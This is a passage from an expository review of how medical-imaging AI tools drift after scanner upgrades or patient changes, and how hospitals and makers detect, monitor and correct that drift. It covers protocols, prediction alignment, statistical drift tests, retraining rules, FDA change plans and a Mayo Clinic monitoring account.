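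Kelly and colleagues met a similar problem in live use. From November 2023 to February 2024, Google's model read new mammograms from 12 London sites without showing the results to staff. The team had set the model's thresholds on data from about 2016. After two weeks, its recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The team raised the thresholds, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, while the first readers' rate was 4.7% at both services. The model's rate was then within the target of two percentage points of the first readers' rate at the first service, but not at the second.

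The London results are harder to interpret than the Scottish ones because the machines, the readers' habits and the mix of patients all changed over the eight years, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. There is still little evidence on upgrades outside mammography. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software*, still described the effect of such updates on AI as unclear.

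None of these experiments can show whether patients do better when a hospital controls its settings. The phantom had no disease, and in Scotland and London the AI's output affected nobody's care. If a tool's recall rate rose from 10% to 30%, it would flag 200 more women in every 1,000, but a human reader might dismiss most of those flags, though checking them would take time. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to assign some hospitals to a standard protocol and others to their usual practice, then count cancers found late and unnecessary biopsies in both groups.

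### What a standard protocol fixes

The case for a standard protocol therefore rests on preventing known technical failures. For a lung-nodule tool, it might contain the following.

| Part of the protocol | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Tube voltage, a permitted dose range for each body size, no contrast |
| Reconstruction | 1 mm slices, medium-soft kernel, named method and software version |
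| Names and metadata | Protocol name and version, one agreed series description, coded body part |
| Quality checks | Whole lung in view, little motion, correct series sent to the AI |
| Acceptance test | The model's results on test scans before and after an upgrade |
| Notice | Scanner, planned change and date, sent to the AI team in advance |

Sconfienza (2026), in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, recommends recording most of these settings with every scan, along with the version of the AI tool and the series it analysed. This is expert advice, not a measured result, but the records would make a shift much easier to trace. In Grampian, the researchers found the upgrade by looking through the image headers after they saw the recall rate jump.

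Naming standards keep the labels consistent. RadLex is a dictionary of radiology terms, and SNOMED CT covers medical records in general. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an initiative that tells vendors how to combine existing standards, publishes a Scheduled Workflow profile that covers a scan from the order to the display. With agreed codes, a router doesn't have to depend on free text. That dependence let a renamed series stop a model at the Mayo Clinic.

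Quantitative-imaging profiles cover measurements. The Radiological Society of North America set up the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance to write them. A profile states how precise a measurement should be and what the scanner, staff and software must do to achieve it. Suppose repeated measurements of an unchanged nodule vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A difference between two measurements is then probably real, with 95% confidence, only if it exceeds

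$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is 10% of the nodule's volume, the nodule has to grow by about 28% before a doctor can be confident that it grew. This assumes that nothing else changed. If a new kernel alone makes nodules measure 15% larger, 13% of real growth would be enough to reach the 28% threshold.

An acceptance test can detect such effects before they affect patients. The hospital reconstructs the same raw data with the old and new software and runs the locked model on both, without needing any diagnoses. In the study by Mao and colleagues, the number of flagged scans fell from 110 to 52 when only the kernel changed. A drop that large would be enough to stop an upgrade until someone found the cause.

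Finding no changes is less conclusive. If the model's answer changes on none of 200 scans, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 450 scans a year in a hospital that makes 30,000. The test set should also include many known cancers, because mostly healthy scans would reveal new false alarms but few new misses. If the scanner doesn't keep raw data, a phantom is a weaker substitute.

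### Training on varied scans

A model's maker could instead train it on images from many scanners, so that it learns to ignore the differences between them. Unlike a local protocol, this also helps with scans from other hospitals.

But the maker can't train a model on scanners and software that don't exist yet. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, and the Hologic upgrade still tripled its recall rate. Google trained its model on a deliberately broad range of sites, vendors and protocols, and the recall rate still varied between two Hologic machines. Varied training may well have made both models more robust, but it didn't remove the need to check the threshold at each site. Brady and colleagues likewise advise testing a model on the local population before use.

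### Correcting images

Harmonisation software alters images from a new scanner to resemble those from a familiar one. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) does this with a single brightness curve for the whole image. Even a small network for choosing the curve overfitted to its training images, and results on the test images got worse as those on the validation images improved. The training set lacked two of the four classes of breast density, so the network had partly fitted to the patients instead of the scanner.

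Other methods correct the model's internal description of an image rather than the image itself. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compared these descriptions for the same pathology slides scanned on different scanners. A learned correction brought them 16.3% to 38.5% closer together. This is useful evidence that the correction removes scanner effects, but closer descriptions don't necessarily lead to more accurate diagnoses.

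### Correcting predictions

Roschewitz and colleagues correct only the model's final scores. Their three-step method, unsupervised prediction alignment, assumes that the scores should have a similar spread on images from two scanners if the patients are similar.

1. Collect the model's scores from the original scanner and from the new one.
2. For each set, calculate the share of scores at or below every value. Call these shares $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$.
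3. Replace each new score $s$ with the old score that had the same rank:

$$s' = F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big).$$

Suppose 5% of scores on the old scanner exceed a threshold of 0.30. After an upgrade, 15% exceed it, and the top 5% begin at 0.48. The method converts 0.48 into 0.30, so the model flags 5% of patients again. This doesn't require data on which patients have cancer. About 250 examinations from the new scanner were enough for good results, and many screening sites collect 500 within days.

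Roschewitz and colleagues report the effect using Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

| Machine | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment greatly improved the model's performance on the Giotto machine. On the other two, it largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity but didn't improve their sum, so it reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. This is still useful if the hospital had good reason to choose that balance.

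The researchers also simulated a software upgrade and the gradual replacement of a scanner. In both simulations, alignment used each scanner's scores from the previous two weeks and kept the balance steady. But the researchers imitated the upgrade by sharpening stored images, and a real upgrade may change images in other ways. Some of them worked for Kheiron, which had an obvious interest in a remedy.

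The method assumes that the model still ranks patients correctly, because alignment never changes their order. It also assumes that the disease is about as common as before. If a clinic starts using a screening machine for women with lumps, more of the women it scans will have cancer and the scores should rise. Alignment would push the scores back down, and some of those cancers would fall below the threshold. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* for identifying the type of shift before choosing a remedy.

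Automatic alignment could also hide tampering. If an intruder swapped in a model that gave random scores, alignment would restore the usual share of flags, so counting flags would not reveal the swap. The hospital should therefore keep monitoring the uncorrected scores. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes. They also note that regulators would have to agree to the automatic changes in advance.

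A protocol and alignment work best together. The protocol prevents avoidable changes and records the rest, and alignment can correct the threshold once the hospital has identified a change as technical. If the new images have lost the detail the model needs, neither helps much and the maker has to retrain the model.

### Objections to standard protocols

One protocol can't suit every patient, because a large patient needs a higher dose than a small one for an equally clear image, and a patient with a weak heart may need a longer contrast delay. Hospitals also can't simply copy settings between scanners, because each manufacturer has its own kernels. Even on one scanner, people and software may need different images. *Assessing the influence of kernel selection on chest computed tomography image quality* notes that earlier research favoured sharp kernels for assessing nodules but smooth ones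 for computer-aided detection.

This is a good argument against identical settings, but a protocol can still give dose ranges by body size and set a target for image noise. The scanner can also produce two series from the same raw data without extra dose, a sharp one for the radiologist and a smoother one for the AI. Mao and colleagues prefer that the AI use the radiologist's kernel, because it and the radiologist then agree more often on nodule type and radiologists may have more confidence in the tool. But their radiologists used two kernels, a medium-soft one to find nodules and a sharp one to measure them.

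The objection that standard names don't guarantee consistent images is harder to answer. Grampian's five machines were the same make and model and met the national quality standards, but the upgrade still changed how Mia scored their images. Sconfienza warns of systems that are "standards-compliant but functionally broken". Names and codes get the right series to the model, but only testing it on actual images can show whether its results are still correct.

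A narrow protocol can also hide a model's weaknesses. A hospital that used only the medium-soft kernel would have seen Coreline's software perform reasonably well for years. Then a patient might bring a disc from a clinic that uses a sharp kernel, and the software could mislabel a solid nodule as calcified. Before the tool goes live, the hospital should test it on scans that break the protocol, with sharper kernels, thicker slices and lower doses. The AI server can then reject any scan outside the range in which the tool worked and notify the radiologist.

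## Experiments on detecting drift

An AI server can reject a scan with slices that are too thick, but many changes don't show in any single scan. If a software update makes every chest X-ray slightly brighter, each image still looks normal and only the batch is unusual. A drift detector compares a batch of recent scans with a reference set, usually from a period when the model worked well, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. The main attraction of this method is that it requires no diagnoses, since a biopsy or follow-up result can take months to arrive.

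### Tests on metadata

The simplest detectors compare metadata, such as the patients' ages or the type of scanner. For a numerical field, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Write $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ for the shares of each batch with a value of $x$ or less. The KS statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|.$$

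Suppose the reference patients are 31, 42, 50, 58 and 74 years old, and the new patients are 47, 61, 66, 72 and 80. Four of the five reference patients are 58 or younger, but only one of the five new patients is. The gap at 58 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and no other age gives a larger one.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both batches came from the same population. Here it is about 0.36, so the ten ages provide no evidence of drift. With 50 patients in each batch, the same gap would have a p-value below one in a million.

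For categories, the chi-squared test compares the observed count $O$ in each category with the count $E$ that the reference set predicts:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

If 20% of the reference X-rays came from portable machines, a batch of 100 should contain about 20. If it contains 30, then $\chi^2 = 10^2/20 + 10^2/80 = 6.25$. A value this large would occur by chance in about one in 80 batches.

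Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different two distributions are, without asking whether chance could explain the difference. With $P$ and $Q$ for the two distributions and $M$ for their average,

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum P \log_2 \frac{P}{M} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum Q \log_2 \frac{Q}{M}.$$

The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the portable X-ray example it is about 0.01. With 1,000 X-rays and the same percentages, $\chi^2$ would grow tenfold to 62.5, while the divergence would stay at 0.01. A busy hospital needs both kinds of measure, because with enough scans even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

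### Tests on images and predictions

An X-ray has too many pixels to test one by one, so drift detectors usually pass each image through an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. The detectors then test these numbers, called features, instead of the pixels.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the features of two batches. A function $\varphi$ expands each image's features, and MMD is the distance between the two batches' averages:

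$$\text{MMD}^2 = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \varphi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \varphi(y_j) \right\|^2.$$

The expansion can detect changes that plain averages miss. If one batch has feature values 0 and 0 and the other has −1 and 1, both average 0. With $\varphi(x) = (x, x^2)$, the averages become (0, 0) and (0, 1), and MMD² is 1. To test whether chance could produce the measured distance, the software shuffles the images between the two batches many times and counts how often the shuffled batches are at least as far apart.

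A drift detector can also compare the model's own predictions over time. This takes little extra work because the hospital already has the scores. If a nodule-detection model gave 4% of reference scans a high score and now gives 9% a high score, something has changed, but it may simply be that more patients have nodules.

*CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) describes an early design that combined metadata, image features and predictions. The researchers trained a chest X-ray classifier partly on images taken at a Spanish hospital up to 2012, then replayed the hospital's 11,509 test images from 2014 in date order. They applied KS tests to numerical values and chi-squared tests to categories. The software weighted the results and merged them into a single similarity score so that staff would not have to watch hundreds of charts. Soin and colleagues used the test statistics instead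 of the p-values, which they found noisy and inconsistent.

In simulated drift, the similarity score tended to fall when the classifier's AUROC fell. This is promising, but in early 2014 the hospital switched from labelling with software that read the reports to manual labelling by radiologists, so some of the variation in measured accuracy during the test year could come from the labels.

### COVID-19 as a natural experiment

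In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on a real and very large shift. They used 239,235 frontal chest X-rays from 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Ontario. A research classifier, fine-tuned on 10,000 X-rays from early 2016, looked for 14 findings. Software extracted the reference labels from the radiologists' reports.

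COVID-19 changed the images in two ways. Hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, suddenly became frequent, and patients with other diseases stayed away. Kore and colleagues note that both changes were obvious to radiologists.

The experiments compared four ways to detect the change. One tracked the classifier's accuracy using the labels. The other three used MMD without labels, on autoencoder features, on the classifier's 14 predictions, or on both together. Each comparison in the COVID-19 experiment used 500 X-rays from an earlier period and 500 from a later one, with 30 days between the periods.

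The average AUROC barely changed during the first wave, but the combined detector flagged the start and end of the wave after a delay.

Kore and colleagues then created artificial shifts by replacing part of a random sample with patients from a single group, such as men, inpatients or one hospital site. They increased the replaced share from 5% to 50% and repeated each step ten times, with 4,000 images in each batch. Larger shifts were easier to detect. The combined detector was usually the most sensitive, and the one using predictions alone was nearly as sensitive.

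Sensitivity varied a lot between patient groups. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined detector, but it took 30% for patients over 65. Part of this gap comes from the design. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement raised their share to about 11%, whereas patients over 65 already made up 62%, so the 30% replacement raised theirs only to about 73%. The detector still needed a change in share more than twice as large for older patients, and Kore and colleagues could not explain why. They warn that a detector may protect some patient groups better than others.

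Batch size mattered just as much. Adding men to batches of 500 images never brought the p-value below 0.1. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once men had replaced 40% of the sample. The COVID-19 experiment succeeded with only 500 images per batch, probably because that change was so drastic. A hospital shouldn't expect 500 images to reveal a modest shift.

A stable AUROC didn't rule out drift. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and Kore and colleagues averaged it over 14 findings, so a drop on one could have little effect on the average. In their test of a shift between hospital sites, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while results for individual findings changed more. The classifier may also have coped well with the new images because it could recognise hazy patches without having a label for COVID-19.

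The checking procedure can also go out of date. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, 8% of a tool's alerts are wrong in men and 20% in women. Each month the hospital checks 90 alerts in men and 10 in women, to match its patients, and finds about 9% wrong. If the patients become 90% female and the hospital keeps the old sample, it still finds about 9%, although the true figure has doubled to about 19%. A drift alarm would prompt the hospital to change the sample.

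Kore and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy for the detector to warn about, so the COVID-19 result does not show that it protected anyone. They support drift detection because an alarm should prompt a new evaluation of the model.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested whether drift alarms correspond to harm by building a case in which harm was impossible. The last step of an image classifier typically multiplies the features by fixed weights and adds up the results, so different features can give the same score. For example, if the score is the sum of two features, a change from (2, 3) to (4, 1) leaves it at 5. Badea and colleagues calculated changes like this for two public chest X-ray classifiers that altered the features but left every prediction the same. In all six tests, the detector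 that monitored features raised an alarm and the one that monitored predictions did not.

They also altered 2,000 X-rays in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, blur and rotation. The prediction detector raised an alarm in 52% of these tests. The feature detector did so in 97%, which is too often to help a hospital decide which changes deserve attention.

The signal that best predicted harm depended on the definition of harm. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted harm measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer. On that measure, neither feature signal did better than assuming the same average loss for every change. MMD on the features best predicted lost AUROC. These results come from simulated changes and weak classifiers. Neither model reached the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers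 had set in advance. They kept both models but narrowed their claims.

Missed errors are harder to fix than false alarms. When a new guideline changes which nodules count as suspicious, the scans and the model's scores stay the same, so no test on inputs or predictions can detect the resulting errors, however many scans the hospital collects. Soin and colleagues assumed that the link between image and disease stayed fixed. A model can also start to fail on a small group of patients while barely changing the overall distribution. If patients with a rare implant make up 0.5% of scans, the largest KS gap they can cause is 0.005. A hospital therefore still has to check a sample of results against diagnoses, even when its drift detector raises no alarm.

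### Windows and false alarms

The number of scans in each comparison, called the window, determines which shifts a detector can find and how quickly. For two batches of $n$ scans, a KS gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

$$1.36\sqrt{2/n}.$$

The value is 0.086 for a window of 500 scans and 0.030 for a window of 4,000. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day fills the smaller window in 5 days and the larger in 40.

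Suppose a scanner update creates a gap of 0.2 between old and new images. After four days, the new images make up 80% of a 5-day window, so the gap there is 0.16 and the detector raises an alarm. They make up only 10% of a 40-day window, where the gap is 0.02 and goes unnoticed. The long window is better for a slow change in the patients that creates a gap of 0.05, because the short one will usually miss it however long the hospital waits, so it makes sense to run both. Another approach is to use cumulative-sum charts, which add up small deviations as they occur.

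Testing many variables makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests 20 unrelated metadata fields at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the hospital tests each field at 0.25%, and the overall chance falls to about 5%. But if the hospital repeats the tests every day, it can still expect a false alarm on about 18 days a year. A stricter level would reduce this but would miss more small shifts. Requiring a minimum size of shift, or an alarm on several days in a row, also reduces false alarms.

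### Stress tests before deployment

A manufacturer can simulate likely changes before release to learn which ones harm the model's performance. Kuhn and Buettner (2025) automated this with ModelAuditor, a tool described in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*. It uses a language model to ask the user where the imaging model will run, choose suitable accuracy measures and simulated changes, run the tests and write a report. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs less than 50 cents.

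Kuhn and Buettner tested the method on a prize-winning melanoma classifier, specifying that rural clinics would use smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. Its AUROC also fell by more than 15% on a separate set of photographs with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions. That supports the warning, although those photographs may have differed from the training images in other ways.

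However, the written report needs checking. It stated that the classifier "would miss every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing 53% of them, and the classifier already missed 41% before any change in brightness. A clinic that read only the summary would have underestimated the danger.

ModelAuditor also suggests changes to the training images. In tests on skin photographs, pathology slides and chest X-rays, retraining with these changes recovered only 15% to 25% of the lost performance. Stress tests are also limited to the simulated changes that a person or language model selects.

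### After an alarm

When an alarm goes off, staff should first investigate. They can break the result down by scanner, clinic and patient group, look for recent updates, and have radiologists review a sample of cases. Kore and colleagues found no trustworthy automated way to identify the cause of drift, so people have to do this work.

If the cause may be dangerous, the hospital can restrict the tool while it investigates, for example by switching it off for one scanner. The longer-term remedy depends on the cause:

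- **Recalibrate** when the model still ranks patients well but its scores have shifted, as Kheiron did after the Grampian upgrade.
- **Retrain** when the images or the disease have changed so much that the ranking itself is worse. This takes the maker new labelled scans and a new round of testing.
- **Roll back** when a new version of the model or the scanner software caused the problem and the old version still works. Undoing a security patch to restore accuracy would reopen the security hole.
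- **Withdraw** when the tool no longer helps enough to justify its errors, or nobody can find the cause.

A hospital can usually restrict or withdraw a tool on its own authority. Retraining is up to the maker, who then has to decide whether the new model is safe to release.

### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turned that decision into explicit rules. Each time the maker retrains a model, the software tests it on a fixed set of patients that is never used for training. It separately checks how the model already in use performs on the newest data.

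| Output | Main trigger | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The new model falls below a safety floor | Do not release it |
| Clinical review | It is barely above the floor, or clearly worse than a fixed reference | Clinicians check it first |
| Conditional approval | The new data show minor drift, or there is a concern about fairness or explanations | Release it with closer monitoring |
| Approve | It passes every check | Release it |
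| Alarm | The model in use does badly on new data, or the data show major drift | Investigate the model in use |

The alarm is separate because the two models can be in different states. The worst case is a rejection with an alarm, because the model in use may be failing and there is no safe replacement.

Afdideh and colleagues first tried the rules on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the records of 20,336 intensive care patients. They ran 11 rounds of retraining and designed the last five to trigger particular outputs. In the final round, they corrupted the labels and measurements of 25,000 records. Sensitivity fell to 0.428, below the floor of 0.65, and the software rejected the model and raised the alarm. This confirms that the software follows its rules, but it doesn't show that the software would catch unplanned drift.

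Some of the rules also look doubtful. One new model went to clinical review because its sensitivity had dropped to 0.702 from a reference of 0.723. In the next round sensitivity fell to 0.697, yet the software approved the model. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the reference would have sent it to review, but the full system deferred that comparison. There is also a gap between the drift thresholds. The drift score is the share of 34 measurements whose KS test is significant after a Bonferroni correction. A score from 0.30 to 0.70 counts as minor drift and one above 0.90 as major, so a score of 0.80 counts as neither. Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative, and a maker should not copy them.

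A more informative test used real differences between two hospitals. The software compared reference patients from Hospital A with 100 batches of other patients from the same hospital and 100 batches from Hospital B.

| Patients per batch | Average drift score, Hospital B | Hospital B batches detected at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |
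| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% |

No batch from Hospital A caused a false alarm. The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row, but the score rose with batch size because larger samples make more of the KS tests significant. With a fixed threshold of 0.30, a small clinic could therefore miss a shift that a large hospital would detect at once, so each site needs either a set batch size or its own threshold.

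The other trial involved a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI. Its Dice score measures the overlap with an expert's outline, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The fixed test set held 200 patients scanned after treatment. Training began with scans from similar patients, and scans from before surgery were added later. The test score peaked at 0.742 after the first 200 pre-surgery scans, then fell to 0.698 as more were added, while performance on the incoming scans rose as high as 0.931. The software rejected all five later models because they scored below the best released version. A maker that tested only on new scans would have released a model that had become worse on post-treatment scans.

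Chance could explain some of those rejections. Dice scores had a standard deviation of about 0.31 between patients, so an average over 200 patients has a standard error of about 0.022. The software rejected one model for a drop of 0.019, which is smaller than that standard error. In an earlier version of the paper, Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for monitoring samples of fewer than about 500 patients, but the brain tumour rules compare averages without them.

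### Changes agreed in advance

In the United States, a maker may need a new FDA submission before it changes an authorised model in a way that could affect safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan, the maker can carry out the changes in that plan without another submission. The plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The current guidance on these plans dates from August 2025 and is not binding.

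For example, a plan might let the maker of a nodule detector adjust the detector's threshold for new scanner software if sensitivity drops by no more than 2 percentage points. This limit should apply to the confidence interval as well as the average. If tests show a gain of 1 point with an interval from −3 to +5, the update fails, because a loss of 3 points is still plausible. Such a plan could let the maker respond much faster to an upgrade like Grampian's, but it would not cover changing the detector to diagnose pneumonia.

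Afdideh and colleagues point out that the EU has no equivalent route. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes that the maker planned and documented don't need a new assessment, but it is still unclear which other changes count as substantial. They also cite Babic and colleagues' review of 943 reports to the FDA's adverse event database. Gradual drift doesn't count as an adverse event, so a model can get steadily worse without anyone filing a report.

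### Models that change beneath a device

Change control plans assume that the device maker decides when its model changes. But a product that drafts radiology reports may send its requests to a general-purpose language model run by another company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the model's developer, not the device maker, may then start a change. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the outside model can influence when the product refuses a request, how it formats its answers and which version is running.

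The FDA asks for advice on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. The agency set a comment deadline of 19 October 2026 and states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options for handling changes, which range from the maker only documenting a change in its own quality system to needing the FDA's authorisation before making it. A change control plan is one possible tool between these two options.

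The FDA also asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes to an outside model. Its ideas for monitoring include repeating benchmark tests against preset thresholds and having clinicians review samples of real outputs. Another idea is a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the FDA confidential information to use when reviewing products built on the model. That would help the FDA assess the original model, but the maker would still need to hear about updates. The National Law Review advises makers to require timely notice of changes in their contracts.

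Notice of an outside change to the model is useful because such changes are hard to detect. The maker can't check the hash of a file on another company's server, and a generative model's answers can vary even when nothing has changed. The maker therefore has to run each test scan many times and compare the frequencies of the answers. If the model reported a known fracture in 90 of 100 runs last month and in 70 of 100 this month, chance is an unlikely explanation. A drop from 90 to 87 would be weak evidence of a change, and the maker would need thousands of runs to distinguish such a small change from noise.

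## Monitoring AI outputs in hospitals

A maker can rerun the same test scans thousands of times to look for a change in its model, but a hospital mostly has only the results that its tools produce for real patients each day. Output-consistency monitoring checks whether those results stay in line with the model's past outputs, with other models' outputs or with radiologists' reports. A hospital can make these comparisons within days. But they measure only agreement, and a model can agree with its past outputs, another model and the radiologist when all of them are wrong.

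The evidence comes from live services, replays and registries. In a live service, staff monitor tools that doctors are using, so any problems they find arose in real use. In a replay, researchers test a monitoring method by running stored scans through a tool, which doesn't affect anyone's care. A registry collects results from many hospitals so that each can compare itself with the others.

### What each comparison can reveal

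Suppose a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain flagged 8% of a hospital's head CTs last year and 14% this month. The tool's outputs alone don't show why. If radiologists' reports also mention bleeds nearly twice as often, the hospital is probably treating more patients with bleeds. If the reports mention bleeds as often as last year, most of the extra flags are probably false alarms, perhaps because of a scanner update.

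Comparing the tool's outputs with its past outputs can also miss errors that cancel out. If a new version of the tool raises 30 new false alarms a month and stops flagging 30 real bleeds, the number of flags stays the same. A comparison with the radiologists' reports would expose both errors. A second model might also expose them, and its answer is ready before the radiologist opens the scan.

All three comparisons would probably show a sudden change if an intruder replaced the model on the AI server, but they would do little to detect a forged scan. In the CT-GAN experiment, most of the scans with cancers removed fooled both the radiologists and the AI, so monitoring software would have recorded agreement. The comparisons would also miss some wrong objectives, since a tool that learned to copy radiologists' reports will agree with them even when they miss a cancer.

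### A live service at the Mayo Clinic

Cook and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, give one of the few detailed accounts of monitoring AI in live practice. They look after 17 AI tools that the clinic built itself. Twelve outline or measure parts of the body, and the other five process images, for example by removing noise. Together the tools run more than 10,000 times a week.

The team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024. Software emails the IT staff when a run crashes or uses too much memory. Each week the team checks how often each tool ran, using control charts that compare the count with upper and lower limits based on data from before the current year. Once a year the team reviews each tool in depth and asks its users for their views.

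Two of the weekly counts fell to zero because scans stopped reaching the tools. A tool that traces nerve fibres on brain MRI stopped receiving scans when technologists changed the series description. Support staff ran it on request until the team had rewritten the routing rules. Scans for a tool that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy still had the right descriptions, but changes to the clinic's technical architecture kept them from reaching it. The team retired that tool because a similar model was already in use elsewhere in the clinic.

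Counting each tool separately was important because the total would have fallen by only 0.3% when the nerve-fibre tool stopped. That tool averages 29 runs a week, while one that measures fat and muscle accounts for about 8,200. Separate counts are less useful for rarely used tools, because a week without runs may be due to chance. If runs arrive at random, a tool that averages 29 a week will practically never have an empty week by chance, but the least-used tool, which averages three, would have one about every 20 weeks ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$).

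A run count also doesn't show whether anyone used the result. For four of the tools, radiologists can accept a result, reject it or send it for correction, and the software records each click. One week the clicks on the fat-and-muscle results rose far above the usual range. A new user who wanted kidney-stone measurements had been clicking on the wrong tool's results, so the team improved its training material.

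The hardest fault to diagnose affected a tool that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain. When it crashed, specialists had to draw the outline from scratch, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 to 44 minutes. They reported the crashes one at a time, and each looked like a separate problem. The monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%.

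At the annual review, the team put the cases together and found that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which register individual X-ray photons and can make finer images. The tool was failing on large image matrices and thin slices, which these scanners often produce. The scanner type itself wasn't the cause, because many scans from the same machines ran normally. The team stopped sending the tool images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. Patients lost little from this change, because the tool had often run for over an hour on the large images before crashing, and a specialist can draw the outline by hand in less time. The team also started work on a new model.

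Most of these discoveries began with run counts or crashes, and none began with a measured fall in accuracy. When a tool finishes normally but outlines the wrong structure, the team usually finds out only if somebody reports it. For three tools, the clinic keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected, and the overlap between the original and corrected outlines measures accuracy directly. Cook and colleagues use this overlap to investigate failures but report no trend over time.

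Mayo's experience is good evidence that simple counts catch routing faults and crashes, but weaker evidence that they catch drift, where a model keeps running and gives slightly worse answers. A hospital that buys its tools may find the work harder than Mayo did, because Mayo's team can read its own tools' logs and build a replacement model.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A chart that evaluates each week separately can miss a small change that lasts for months. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from one scan to the next. The risk-adjusted version also adjusts for each patient's characteristics, so that a run of elderly patients doesn't look like drift.

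Let $p$ be the probability that the tool gives a positive result for a patient of a certain age and sex if it behaves as it did before. The odds of a positive result are $p/(1-p)$. The chart tests whether something has multiplied those odds by a factor $R$, in which case the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{Rp}{1 - p + Rp}.$$

After each scan, the software calculates how much more likely the result would be under the new probability than under the old one. The logarithm of that ratio is the scan's weight $W$:

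$$W_{\text{positive}} = \ln\frac{p'}{p} = \ln\frac{R}{1-p+Rp}, \qquad W_{\text{negative}} = \ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p} = \ln\frac{1}{1-p+Rp}.$$

The software adds the weights together and, in the usual design, returns the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t).$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$.

Suppose the expected rate of positive results is 0.1 and the hospital wants to detect a doubling of the odds. A positive result adds $\ln(2/1.1)$, or about 0.60, and a negative one subtracts $\ln 1.1$, or about 0.095. If nothing has changed, the weights average about −0.026 a scan, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. If the odds have doubled, 18.2% of results are positive and the average weight is

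$$0.182 \times 0.60 - 0.818 \times 0.095 \approx 0.03.$$

With an illustrative limit of 4, the alarm sounds after about 130 scans. A lower limit would raise the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

Risk adjustment changes the weights from patient to patient. If the expected probability for an 85-year-old is 0.3, a positive result adds only 0.43, because it is less surprising at that age, and a negative result subtracts 0.26.

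Detection speed depends on the size of the change and how common positive results are. After the mammography upgrade in Grampian, Mia's recall rate rose from roughly 10% to 30%. On the chart above, a jump of that size would reach the limit after about 35 examinations. For a finding with an expected rate of only 1%, if the odds doubled, the chart would take about 1,060 scans to reach the same limit.

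### The FAMOS replay

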